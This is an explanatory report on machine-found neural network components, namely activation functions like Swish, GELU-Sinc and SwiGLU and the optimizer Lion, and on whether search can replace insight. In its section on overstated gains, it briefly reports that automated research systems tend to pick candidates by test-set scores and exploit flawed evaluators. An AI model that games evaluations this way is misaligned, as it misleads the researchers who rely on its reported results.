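# Machine-found neural network components and whether large-scale search can replace insight

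## What is searched for and what counts as insight

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to data. People have traditionally chosen everything else: the formulas inside the network, the way its parts connect, and the rule that does the fitting. Since about 2016, many researchers have left some of these choices to automated search, in which a computer generates candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace the practice to the late 1980s and credit the wide interest in it to a 2016 preprint by Zoph and Le. In more recent searches, a language model writes the candidates, which include whole programs and mathematical constructions as well as parts of networks.

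Most of the network components these searches found beat the human design only slightly, and often only in the setting where the search took place. People disagree about what to conclude from that.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the layer. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed formula, the activation function. For example, a layer might have two inputs, 2 and 1, and two outputs. If the weights for one output are 0.5 and −1 and its constant is 0.2, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.2. If the weights for the other are −1 and 0.5 and its constant is 0.3, the sum is −1.2. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer's outputs are 0.2 and 0. With the hyperbolic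 tangent, an older S-shaped function, the outputs would be about 0.197 and −0.834. A search for a new activation function tries other formulas in this last step of the layer.

The formula must be nonlinear. If its graph were a straight line, two layers in a row would be equivalent to a single layer with different weights, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Adding layers would not let the network compute anything that one layer couldn't.

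The architecture is the plan of the network, which sets how many layers it has, their kinds and widths, and which layers feed into which. The optimizer is the rule that changes the weights during training. Plain gradient descent computes how steeply the error rises as each weight rises (the gradient) and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Other optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, or rescale the step for each weight separately.

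The error is called the loss. For a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the piece that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. A network can lower its loss on the training data by memorising them, so researchers also measure the loss on data they set aside, which is called the validation loss. Careful researchers hold back a further portion, the test set, for a single measurement at the end.

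In the notation of White and colleagues, a search aims to find the architecture *a* in a set *A* that minimises the validation loss L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) stands for the weights that minimise the training loss L_train(w, a). Because one minimisation sits inside another, each candidate in principle needs its own training run before it can be scored, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore often score candidates on a proxy task, which is smaller and needs less compute than the task they care about, and hope for transfer, meaning that a gain on the proxy persists on other tasks or at larger scale.

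### Search space, proposer, evaluator

Any automated search has three parts. The search space is the set of candidates the search can produce. The proposer generates the next candidate, and the evaluator is the automatic test that scores each candidate.

The simplest proposer draws candidates at random. Keeping the best-scoring ones is called random search, and it is the usual baseline for more complex methods. Evolutionary search repeatedly alters the better-scoring candidates and keeps the best of the results. A proposer can also be a small network that learns from earlier scores, or a language model. When each candidate is a piece of code, the search is called program search.

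*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the language-model version with a toy problem: place 15 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that arranges the circles, and an evaluator scores the arrangement. The model then tries again, given some of the earlier attempts and their scores. A separate component, the search algorithm, chooses which attempts to include.

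Automated search usually still relies on human insight. People define the search space, and according to White and colleagues, most popular spaces in architecture search draw heavily on the best hand-designed networks of their day. One well-known space of 423,624 architectures follows two human designs for image recognition, ResNet and Inception. A small space with many decisions already made by hand makes a good architecture easy to find, but it leaves less room for something new than a large space of primitive building blocks, which takes much longer to search. People may also start the search from a good existing design, which is called a warm start.

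People also design the evaluator, choosing the data, the measure and the length of the trial run. Mistakes in these choices are serious because a search will exploit them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several evaluators in earlier work that a candidate could satisfy without solving the problem, and had to repair them before they could compare systems. In most language-model systems, people also write the proposer's rule for selecting past candidates and fix it before the run begins, although Farahbakhsh and colleagues' own system lets the model direct the search. The machine's contribution is usually the individual proposals, which it makes in large numbers.

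### The disagreement

If a machine tests thousands of candidates and the best one beats the human design by a percent or two, does that show that experimentation cannot replace ideas?

Some people think search depends on human insight. Common search spaces for architectures can hold 10^20 or more candidates, far too many to test, so someone must first have an idea of which region is promising, and the search only refines that idea. In their view, the large steps came from people. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceded in May 2026 that AI systems had not yet produced a paradigm shift like the transformer, the human-designed architecture behind today's language models.

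Others answer that a small gain reflects a narrow search space, a proxy task that needs little compute, and a baseline that people had already spent years tuning. Most human research yields small gains too, and these add up. This side's historical argument comes from Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. Clark partly agrees with this side. In issue 457 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he suspects that much of AI research, perhaps most of it, is basic engineering that current systems can already do competently. His two opinions are compatible, because a field can spend most of its working hours on routine improvement even if most of its turning points come from something else.

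### Brute force and insight

Brute force here means testing many candidates and choosing by score, with little prior reason to expect any particular one to work. An insight is an explanation or reformulation that lets people tell in advance which candidates should work, and that also applies to new cases.

The remark about straight lines is a small insight in this sense. It rules out every straight-line activation function at once, without any training runs, for networks of any width and depth. A brute-force search whose space included straight lines would have to test them one at a time, and the bad scores would not explain why they failed.

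A continuous range lies between these two. If one candidate in 100,000 is an improvement, a blind sampler needs 100,000 tests on average to find one. Knowledge that excludes 99% of the failures cuts that to about 1,000, and a theory so good that every second proposal works cuts it to two. Search does not turn into insight at any particular point on this range. The LessWrong essay *You can't skip exploration* treats research taste this way, as the ability to come up with promising proposals more often, perhaps combined with an ability to tell the better ones from the worse. It adds that even the best reasoner would still have to run experiments wherever the details are unknown. On this view, better judgement makes each experiment worth more, and a person or machine that has it has no less use for experiments.

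Searches also differ in the feedback they use. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), an evolutionary search that receives only a single score has no guidance on where to look next, so it maintains parallel pools of candidates as a "brute-force diversity strategy". In a hypothesis-driven search, each step uses a diagnosis of the previous one, so the steps must run in sequence, whereas an evolutionary search is easy to spread over many machines. A laboratory with enough hardware can therefore make up for some of what it lacks in understanding, though nobody has a general rule for how much hardware this takes.

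Some useful work may not require taste. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on machine learning in physics, says that current discovery systems built on language models do not appear to have taste, but predicts that they will still help by running through the many ways a physical model could be wrong. That work only requires candidates that are diverse and runnable.

Insight can also come after a discovery. *ResearchEVO* (2026) says that in many of the most important discoveries, experiment came first and theory explained the result later. It adds that current evolutionary systems automate the discovery but leave the explanation to people. The claim goes too far where it covers every major breakthrough, since Einstein had general relativity before astronomers measured the eclipse of 1919. But the weaker claim, that explanation often follows discovery, still means that people may learn something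 from a component that a machine found blindly. The component's score alone will not show whether they did.

### Why the best of many scores overstates the gain

Evaluators are noisy. The same network trained twice from different random starting weights will get slightly different validation scores. Anyone who tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score therefore tends to keep a lucky one, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

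Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measurement has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for how much the measured gain of the top-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain. When all candidates are equally good, this excess is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where K is the number of candidates. That maximum is about 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16 and 3.24 for K = 1,000. The top-scoring candidate in this search will therefore appear to beat the baseline by 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65 points, on average.

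A single candidate would reach 0.65 by luck only about once in 1,700 tries, so the figure looks convincing if one overlooks the other 999 candidates. Testing ten times as many candidates would raise the apparent gain only to 0.77. Averaging four training runs per candidate would halve both the noise and the apparent gain, but would take four times the compute. Measuring the winner again, with data and random seeds not used to choose it, takes less compute and gives an average gain of zero, which is the true value.

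The example assumes that candidates' errors are unrelated, but they are often related. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in a real search over standard models for tabular data. They compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The difference reached 0.27 points, below the upper bound of 1.30 they had calculated from the noise in a single model's score. Some of the gap between these figures arises because the bound measures the excess over an average candidate, not a well-chosen one. Another reason is that all candidates were tested on the same rows, so an easy or difficult sample moved their scores together and gave none an advantage. Noise from random starting weights differs between candidates, so it does not cancel in this way. The 0.65 points are therefore realistic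 for a search in which that kind of noise dominates, but too high when candidates mostly share their errors.

When the evaluation set is very small, the entire measured gain can be an overstatement. Hu and Tang had a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeatedly rewrite its own instructions for two text-classification tasks, starting from competent instructions and keeping whatever scored better on 16 examples. In the first four runs on each task, the average measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on 600 separate examples changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Instructions are not network components and 16 examples is a tiny set, so the size of the overstatement does not carry over to the searches of the last ten years, but the same mechanism applies to them. It also persists when the research itself is automated. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) presents evidence that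 two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, tend to choose the candidate that looks best on the test set.

### Five questions for each case

So a reported gain can come from the proposer, the people who built the search space, or luck. Five questions help to tell these sources apart.

1. Who set the search space? If people built it around designs that already worked, even a candidate drawn at random may do well, and the credit belongs largely to them.

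2. How large was the gain, next to the noise and under equal conditions? Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite a case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which better training methods together with a wider network added 3% to test accuracy and the choice of the best architecture added less than 1%. Computing time can mislead just as badly. The system that Zhang and Zhao had built beat two established rivals on 59.4% of a set of tasks, and on only 34.3% once they stopped selecting on test data and held all three systems to the same time and hardware. Unequal computing accounted for most of the drop.

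3. Did the gain transfer to other tasks, other data and larger networks, preferably in the hands of people who had no part in the search?

4. Did people already have the idea? A search that arrives at a formula from an older paper has shown that it can find good things, which is worth knowing, but it has added nothing to the stock of ideas.

5. Did anyone learn a principle from the result? Finding out usually takes an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what is lost. Lindauer and Hutter complain that papers on architecture search often change several things at once and leave it unclear which of them produced the improvement. In that state a result can be perfectly usable and still give the next designer no hint about what to try.

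## Activation functions: Swish and later searches

Activation functions suit automated search well. Each is a short formula that a researcher can replace without changing the rest of the network, so the cause of a difference in score is clear. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) surveys 400 of them. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Swish, in 2017, was the first to come from an automated search.

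### The 2017 search

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built their candidate functions from a template they called the core unit. A core unit takes two numbers, x1 and x2, applies a one-input function to each, and combines the results with a two-input function: b(u1(x1), u2(x2)). The researchers chose which functions could fill each slot. The one-input functions included the square, sine, hyperbolic tangent and sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two-input functions included addition, multiplication and the maximum. Feeding the output of one core unit into another gives longer formulas.

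The number of candidates grows quickly with length. With 20 one-input functions and 10 two-input functions, for example, a single core unit has 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 versions, and two in a row have 16 million. The largest spaces in the 2017 search held about 10^12 candidates. Testing them all on a single machine, at one minute each, would take 1.9 million years.

The team therefore tested every candidate only in the small spaces. In the large ones, a small neural network called the controller wrote each formula one component at a time. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, made the controller more likely to choose components that had led to high scores. To score a candidate, the team used it as the activation function in ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, then trained the network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on validation data.

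The best formula was f(x) = x·σ(βx), which the team named Swish. The constant β can stay fixed, or training can adjust it along with the weights. When β is very large, Swish is almost identical to ReLU, and when β is 0 it is the straight line x/2. The table compares some values of Swish at β = 1 with those of ReLU and of GELU, a function that people derived by hand in 2016.

| x | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
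|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Swish (β = 1) | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 4.97 |
| GELU | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 5.00 |

The three functions are nearly equal far from zero. Near zero, Swish replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve that dips below zero and comes back up, so a slightly negative input still produces a nonzero output and gradient.

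Ramachandran and colleagues then replaced ReLU with Swish in larger networks and trained them on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points for Mobile NASNet-A, a network small enough for phones, and by 0.6 points for the larger Inception-ResNet-v2. The search had chosen Swish by its scores on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs, so luck in those scores cannot have inflated the ImageNet figures.

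Swish's advantage over ReLU did not carry over to text. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) trained the same language model with different activation functions and measured its loss on held-out text. The loss was 1.677 with ReLU and slightly worse, 1.683, with Swish. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes to the transformer within one codebase and found a final loss of 1.865 for both functions. After further training on specific tasks, the model with Swish was a little better than the ReLU model at summarising and a little worse at answering questions.

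### Who had the formula first

The formula that the search found had already been published. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed x·σ(x) under the name SiLU in February 2017, eight months before Swish. The second version of the Swish paper, dated 27 October 2017, notes that Swish with β = 1 is the same function.

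Elfwing and colleagues arrived at z·σ(z) through the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network whose hidden units switch on and off at random. A unit whose inputs add up to z is on with probability σ(z) and contributes z when it is on, so its average contribution is z·σ(z). The group had earlier used a sum of these averages to evaluate game positions. They noticed that an ordinary network with z·σ(z) as its activation function would compute the same sum, and they tried it.

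Elfwing and colleagues ran their tests on games, mainly variants of Tetris. In a network with one hidden layer, SiLU averaged 214 points and ReLU 191. In deeper networks the averages were 217 and 215, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

GELU comes from a similar argument. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Their version keeps a unit with probability Φ(x), where x is the unit's input and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. The unit's average output is then x·Φ(x), which is GELU. A unit with input 1 is kept 84% of the time, so GELU(1) is 0.84.

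Both derivations multiply the input by a probability that rises with the input, and they differ only in which bell-shaped distribution the probability comes from. The two curves are so similar that Hendrycks and Gimpel give x·σ(1.702x), which is Swish with β = 1.702, as a quick approximation to GELU. At x = 1, the approximation gives 0.846 and GELU gives 0.841.

It is less clear whether Hendrycks and Gimpel also had x·σ(x) itself in 2016. *SiLU*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library PyTorch, credits them with coining the name SiLU and places the work of Elfwing and of the Swish team later. The November 2018 version of their paper discusses the function and reports that it did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. However, that version came out a year after Swish, so it doesn't show whether they had the function in 2016. Either way, Elfwing's work came before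 Swish.

The rediscovery is good evidence that search can work. Using only accuracy scores from a small network, and no theory of randomly switching units, the controller found a formula that specialists had reached by reasoning. If Elfwing's derivation was a real achievement, the search deserves some credit for finding the same formula.

The researchers' choice of building blocks also helped the search a lot. They had included the sigmoid and multiplication, and one of their two-input functions was σ(x1)·x2, so Swish took only a single core unit. The search also produced no explanation for the result. The probabilistic argument suggests a family of further candidates, one for each bell-shaped distribution, whereas a high score for x·σ(βx) suggests only that similar formulas may be worth trying.

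In Hendrycks and Gimpel's own experiments, the hand-derived GELU lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from ReLU's 8.16% to 7.89%, and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, from 21.77% to 20.74%. These improvements, of 0.3 and 1.0 points, are about as large as Swish's on ImageNet. Swish's small gain is therefore weak evidence about search, because replacing ReLU with a smoother curve brings only a small improvement whether a person or a search proposes the curve.

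The search did make the formula better known. When Shazeer tested activation functions for language models in 2020, he cited Ramachandran and colleagues for Swish and did not mention Elfwing.

### SwiGLU: Swish inside a gate

Swish alone did not improve Shazeer's language model, but he also tried it in a gated layer. Such a layer computes pairs of weighted sums from the same inputs, using different weights for each sum. It applies the activation function only to the first sum in each pair, then multiplies the two, so the first acts as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces gating back to the LSTM, a network design from 1997, and credits Dauphin and colleagues with the gated linear unit (GLU), which uses a sigmoid as the gate.

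Shazeer replaced the sigmoid with other functions, including Swish, which gives the unit called SwiGLU. If the two sums are 2 and −3, SwiGLU outputs Swish(2) × (−3), or about −5.3. If the first sum is −2 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the output is about 0.7.

A gated layer has three weight matrices where the original has two, so it would have an unfair advantage at equal width. Shazeer therefore reduced its width from 3,072 units to 2,048, which keeps the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. The table shows the final losses he measured and those from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, which he co-authored. Lower losses are better, but they can't be compared between the two experiments because the set-ups differ.

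| Function | Shazeer: alone | Shazeer: as a gate | 2021 comparison: alone | 2021 comparison: as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 | 1.865 | 1.832 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 | 1.863 | 1.807 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 | 1.865 | 1.806 |
| Sigmoid | – | 1.663 | – | 1.834 |
| None | – | 1.648 | – | – |

SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041 in Shazeer's experiment, which cut perplexity (roughly the number of options the model is choosing between) by about 4%. In the 2021 comparison, it lowered the loss by 0.059, which cut perplexity by nearly 6%. Luck does not explain the improvement. Shazeer repeated shorter training runs four times per variant, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.003 to 0.010. Even at 0.010, choosing the best of five gated variants would inflate the gain by only about 0.012. All five also beat the ReLU baseline.

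Most of the improvement came from the gating. The last row of the table describes a layer with no activation function, which multiplies the two weighted sums. It is still nonlinear, because the product of two weighted sums is not a weighted sum. That layer achieved 0.029 of the 0.041 improvement. A smooth gate added the rest, and GELU did this as well as Swish. Without the 2017 search, Shazeer could have had practically the same gain from GELU, which people had derived by hand.

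A person invented SwiGLU, but insight in this report's sense played a modest part. Shazeer had reason to try gating because it had worked in other networks, and he tested several variants and recommended those with the best scores. He doesn't explain the result, which he attributes to "divine benevolence". This is close to a search over very few candidates, chosen by someone with good taste. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the theoretical reasons for the result as poorly understood, and looks for them in how gating changes the course of training.

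SwiGLU has been adopted despite the lack of an explanation for why it works. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), the dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma uses the version with GELU.

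### The 2026 search

Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, searched without a preset menu of functions. They used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which language models write new programs based on earlier ones that scored well. The search started from ReLU, and a candidate could be any Python function that turns an array of numbers into another array of the same size within a limit on computation.

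The evaluator was also new, since earlier searches had scored candidates on data similar to the training data. Vitvitskyi and colleagues wanted activation functions that help a network handle unfamiliar data, so they trained small networks on one range of inputs and tested them on another. For example, a network trained on points from a curve between 0 and 0.5 might be tested between 0.5 and 1, and one trained between 0 and 1 might be tested between −1 and 0. The curves were random polynomials, harmonic (wave-like) functions and equations from physics. Small networks learn such curves quickly, so the team could train new ones for every candidate.

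Early in the search, the language models proposed Swish and GELU. This is much weaker evidence than the 2017 rediscovery, because both functions were presumably in the models' training text. One of the programs they wrote even includes a comment praising GELU as a proven choice. Vitvitskyi and colleagues consider such knowledge an advantage because it steers the proposals towards sensible functions. But it also makes the later proposals, which alter the known functions, a better test of what the search can add.

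Two of these later proposals add a wave to GELU:

- GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1 sin(x)
- GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx))

At x = 0.5, GELU gives 0.35, GELUSine 0.39 and GELU-Sinc 0.46.

A third proposal, the "turbulent" function, had by far the lowest test loss of the four new functions that the team analysed most closely. It adds a slowly growing logarithmic curve to a ripple:

sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|/2) + 0.2 · e^(−z²/2) · sin(2x)

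Here z measures how many standard deviations x lies from the mean of all the numbers in the current batch (the group of examples that the network processes together). The ripple is therefore strongest for inputs near the batch mean, and the output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch.

The team then trained larger networks with these functions on four standard tasks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CLRS-30 and ogbg-molhiv. In CLRS-30, a network learns to imitate textbook algorithms and is tested on larger inputs than it trained on. In ogbg-molhiv, it predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and the test molecules have unfamiliar structures. In the table, the synthetic test loss is in thousandths (lower is better), and the other columns are scores out of 100 (higher is better).

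| Function | Synthetic test loss | CIFAR-10 | CLRS-30 | ogbg-molhiv | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8 | 87.4 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 61.0 |

The turbulent function's loss was less than half of GELU's on the synthetic curves, but the function did 13.5 points worse than GELU on ImageNet. The ranking in the first column is almost the reverse of the ranking on CLRS-30, the task closest to the team's goal.

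As the search continued, its candidates used increasingly detailed statistics of the batch and became very elaborate. They achieved excellent scores on the synthetic curves but did badly on photographs, and some ran out of memory. A likely reason is that the statistics of a batch reveal which range its inputs come from, and the evaluator tested a change of range. Vitvitskyi and colleagues had to look for a "sweet spot" earlier in the run, before the candidates became too specialised. Choosing it took human judgement and tests on other tasks, because the evaluator's score kept improving past that point.

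They recommend GELU-Sinc, which beat GELU by 1.3 points on CLRS-30 and 1.8 on ogbg-molhiv, tied it on CIFAR-10 and lost to it by 0.6 points on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't report the spread between training runs, and the team chose GELU-Sinc after seeing the results of ten functions on these same tasks, so some of its lead is probably luck. The gain over ReLU is better supported, since GELU and both of its wavy variants beat ReLU overall, but GELU already provided most of that gain.

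The team also compared the constants the search had chosen, such as the 0.1 in GELUSine, with random values. The search's choice beat most of them on the synthetic curves. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the search had used the same kind of data to select its constants. It also doesn't show whether a random search over whole formulas, with the same amount of computation, would have found something just as good.

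Unlike the 2017 controller, the language models generated reasons for their functions, as comments in the code. Vitvitskyi and colleagues warn that these reasons may be wrong but hope that they will suggest hypotheses. The comment on GELU-Sinc is wrong for positive inputs. It describes the ripple as confined to a region around zero, but when x is large, GELU(x) is almost exactly x, so the added term x · sin(πx)/(2πx) simplifies to sin(πx)/(2π), a wave of constant height 0.16. The ripple shrinks only relative to x, and it is taller than the one in GELUSine.

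The researchers' own explanation is more promising. Ordinary activation functions do not repeat, so a network built from them can fit a wave within the range of its training data but cannot continue it outside that range. Adding a periodic term could let it do so. If this is right, people could predict which functions should help on which data without running another search. But the evidence so far comes largely from an evaluator that included wave-like curves among its targets, which would favour periodic terms in any case. The 2017 search also found candidates with periodic terms, such as cos(x) − x, while scoring on photographs, where continuing a wave is not an obvious advantage.

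## Optimizers: Lion, found by program search, and Muon, derived by hand

An optimizer is harder to search for than an activation function. It is a short program that runs at every training step and carries information over from earlier steps, and a small mistake in it can stop the network from learning. In 2023, a search at Google found Lion, which is competitive with the optimizers people use in practice. A year later, a small group of researchers derived Muon by reasoning about matrices.

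### From gradient descent to AdamW

Plain gradient descent uses only the latest gradient, which is noisy because it comes from a small batch of examples. An optimizer with momentum keeps a running average m of the gradients, updated by m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g, and moves the weight against that average. With β = 0.9, the new gradient g contributes a tenth of the average and earlier gradients contribute the rest.

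Adam also keeps a running average v of the squared gradients, and divides m by √v. If one weight's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10, the ratio is 1 for both, so both weights move equally far. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v does not, so the weight hardly moves. AdamW adds weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) describes Adam and AdamW as having dominated deep learning for nearly a decade. One drawback of AdamW is the memory it needs to store two extra numbers, m and v, for every weight.

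### How the search found Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program search for optimizers. Each program receives a weight, its gradient, the step size and two memory variables, and returns the change to the weight and new values for the memory variables. Each line applies one of more than 40 mathematical functions, such as a square root, a sine or a weighted average. A program can have any number of lines, and AdamW takes nine if two minor details are left out.

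Good programs are very rare in this space. The team scored two million random programs on a small task, and the best was much worse than AdamW. They therefore gave the search a warm start by filling the initial population of 1,000 programs with copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one, altered the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest program. Each alteration inserted a random line, deleted a line, or changed one variable or constant in a line.

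Most alterations of this kind are useless, and many have no effect. Before training a network with a new program, the system checked it for errors and computed a fingerprint of how its outputs depend on its inputs. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the system reused the earlier score. A run generating 200,000 to 300,000 programs therefore had to test only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. By the end of a run, about 70% of the lines in a program did nothing. The team left these lines in during the search because a useless line can become useful once a later alteration refers to it.

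Each test trained a tiny network, either a three-layer image model or a two-layer language model, and took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU V2 chips. Each run of the search used 100 chips for about three days. Because results varied a lot between runs, the team did five runs and then started another round from the best program. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days, or eight years on a single chip.

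Chen and colleagues compared the evolutionary search with random search over programs and with a search that varied only AdamW's constants, giving each baseline four times as much compute. The evolutionary search clearly beat both. Its lead over random search is hard to interpret because the random programs did not start from AdamW. The second baseline did, so the lead over it is better evidence that changing the program's structure achieved something that tuning AdamW could not, at least on the small tasks.

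Those small tasks were a poor guide to the tasks that mattered, some of which were more than 10,000 times larger. Scores on the small task kept rising after results on a larger task had begun to fall, as later happened in the DeepMind search for activation functions. The team therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times as large. Only those that beat the baseline there moved on to a task 100 times as large.

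The program the researchers selected had 21 lines. One of them subtracted a variable from itself, and no later line used the result. An automatic step removed such lines, leaving 12, and the researchers simplified those by hand. They deleted an arcsine and a line that limited the size of the gradient, since the results were no worse without them. Three other lines squared m, took the square root and divided m by it. This gives 1 when m is positive and −1 when it is negative, so they replaced all three with a single sign function. The three lines were probably a remnant of AdamW, with m² in place of v.

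The final simplification merged two averaging lines into one. Chen and colleagues treated the constants in those lines as roughly 0.9 and 1.1, which multiply to 0.99. The program's actual constants, 0.9 and 1.109, multiply to 0.998. An average with a constant of 0.99 reaches back about 100 steps, and one with 0.998 reaches back more than 500. The published optimizer is therefore partly the work of the people who simplified the program the search found.

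### One step of Lion

Lion (EvoLved Sign Momentum) uses three formulas, where w is the weight, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

- c = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
- w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)
- m ← β2·m + (1 − β2)·g

Suppose the momentum m is 0.5, the gradient g is −1, β1 is 0.9 and β2 is 0.99. The mixed value c is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. The update uses only the sign of c, which is positive, so with a step size of 0.0001 and no weight decay, the weight falls by 0.0001. It would fall by the same amount if c were 35. The new momentum is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.485.

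The latest gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the earlier gradients outweighed it. If the gradient stayed at −1, Lion would lower the weight for 30 steps and then start raising it. With 0.99 in both averages, the change of direction would take 40 steps. Using two constants lets Lion average over many past gradients and still respond fairly quickly to new ones.

An ablation shows that Lion benefits from using different constants for its two averages. ViT-B/16, an image-recognition network built on the transformer, reached 80.12% accuracy on ImageNet with AdamW and 80.77% with Lion. When Lion used the same constant for both averages, accuracy fell to 79.54% with 0.9 and 79.90% with 0.99, both below AdamW.

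Most of Lion's components already existed. signSGD also moves weights by the sign alone, and it has a version with momentum. NAdam mixes the latest gradient into the momentum before each step, and AdamW already included weight decay. Lion combined these components in a new way, with separate constants for the momentum's memory and the mixing. Shorter runs of the same search produced a program that tracks squared gradients as AdaGrad, an older hand-designed optimizer, does, and another that resembles AdaBelief. These rediscoveries are less impressive than the 2017 search's rediscovery of SiLU, because AdaGrad and AdaBelief are close relatives of AdamW, where the search began.

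### The claims for Lion and later tests

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to 2% and needed up to five times less compute for pre-training on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million photographs. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies behind these claims, in percent. Augmentation means randomly altering the training photographs so that the network cannot simply memorise them.

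| Network and training | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, no strong augmentation | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| ViT-B/16, strong augmentation | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.34 | 76.45 |
| ViT-L/16, pre-trained on JFT | 87.29 | 88.09 |

The 2% comes from the first row. Augmentation removed two-thirds of that gain, and ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, hardly gained at all. The fivefold saving comes from a smaller network trained with Lion that matched a larger one trained with AdamW on one version of the ImageNet labels. On the standard labels, the saving was threefold. When networks of the same size were trained for equally long on JFT, Lion's advantage was 0.5 to 0.8 points.

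Chen and colleagues expected Lion to have no advantage over AdamW for batches of fewer than 64 examples. When they trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, they saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The Lion models did slightly better on average on language tasks, but they consider perplexity the more reliable measure.

Independent tests on language models agree with that last result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimizer separately by changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. Separate tuning matters because optimizers need different settings. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In a training recipe that many earlier papers had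 used for their baseline, adjusting AdamW's step size alone made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear to double the speed just because the old one was untuned.

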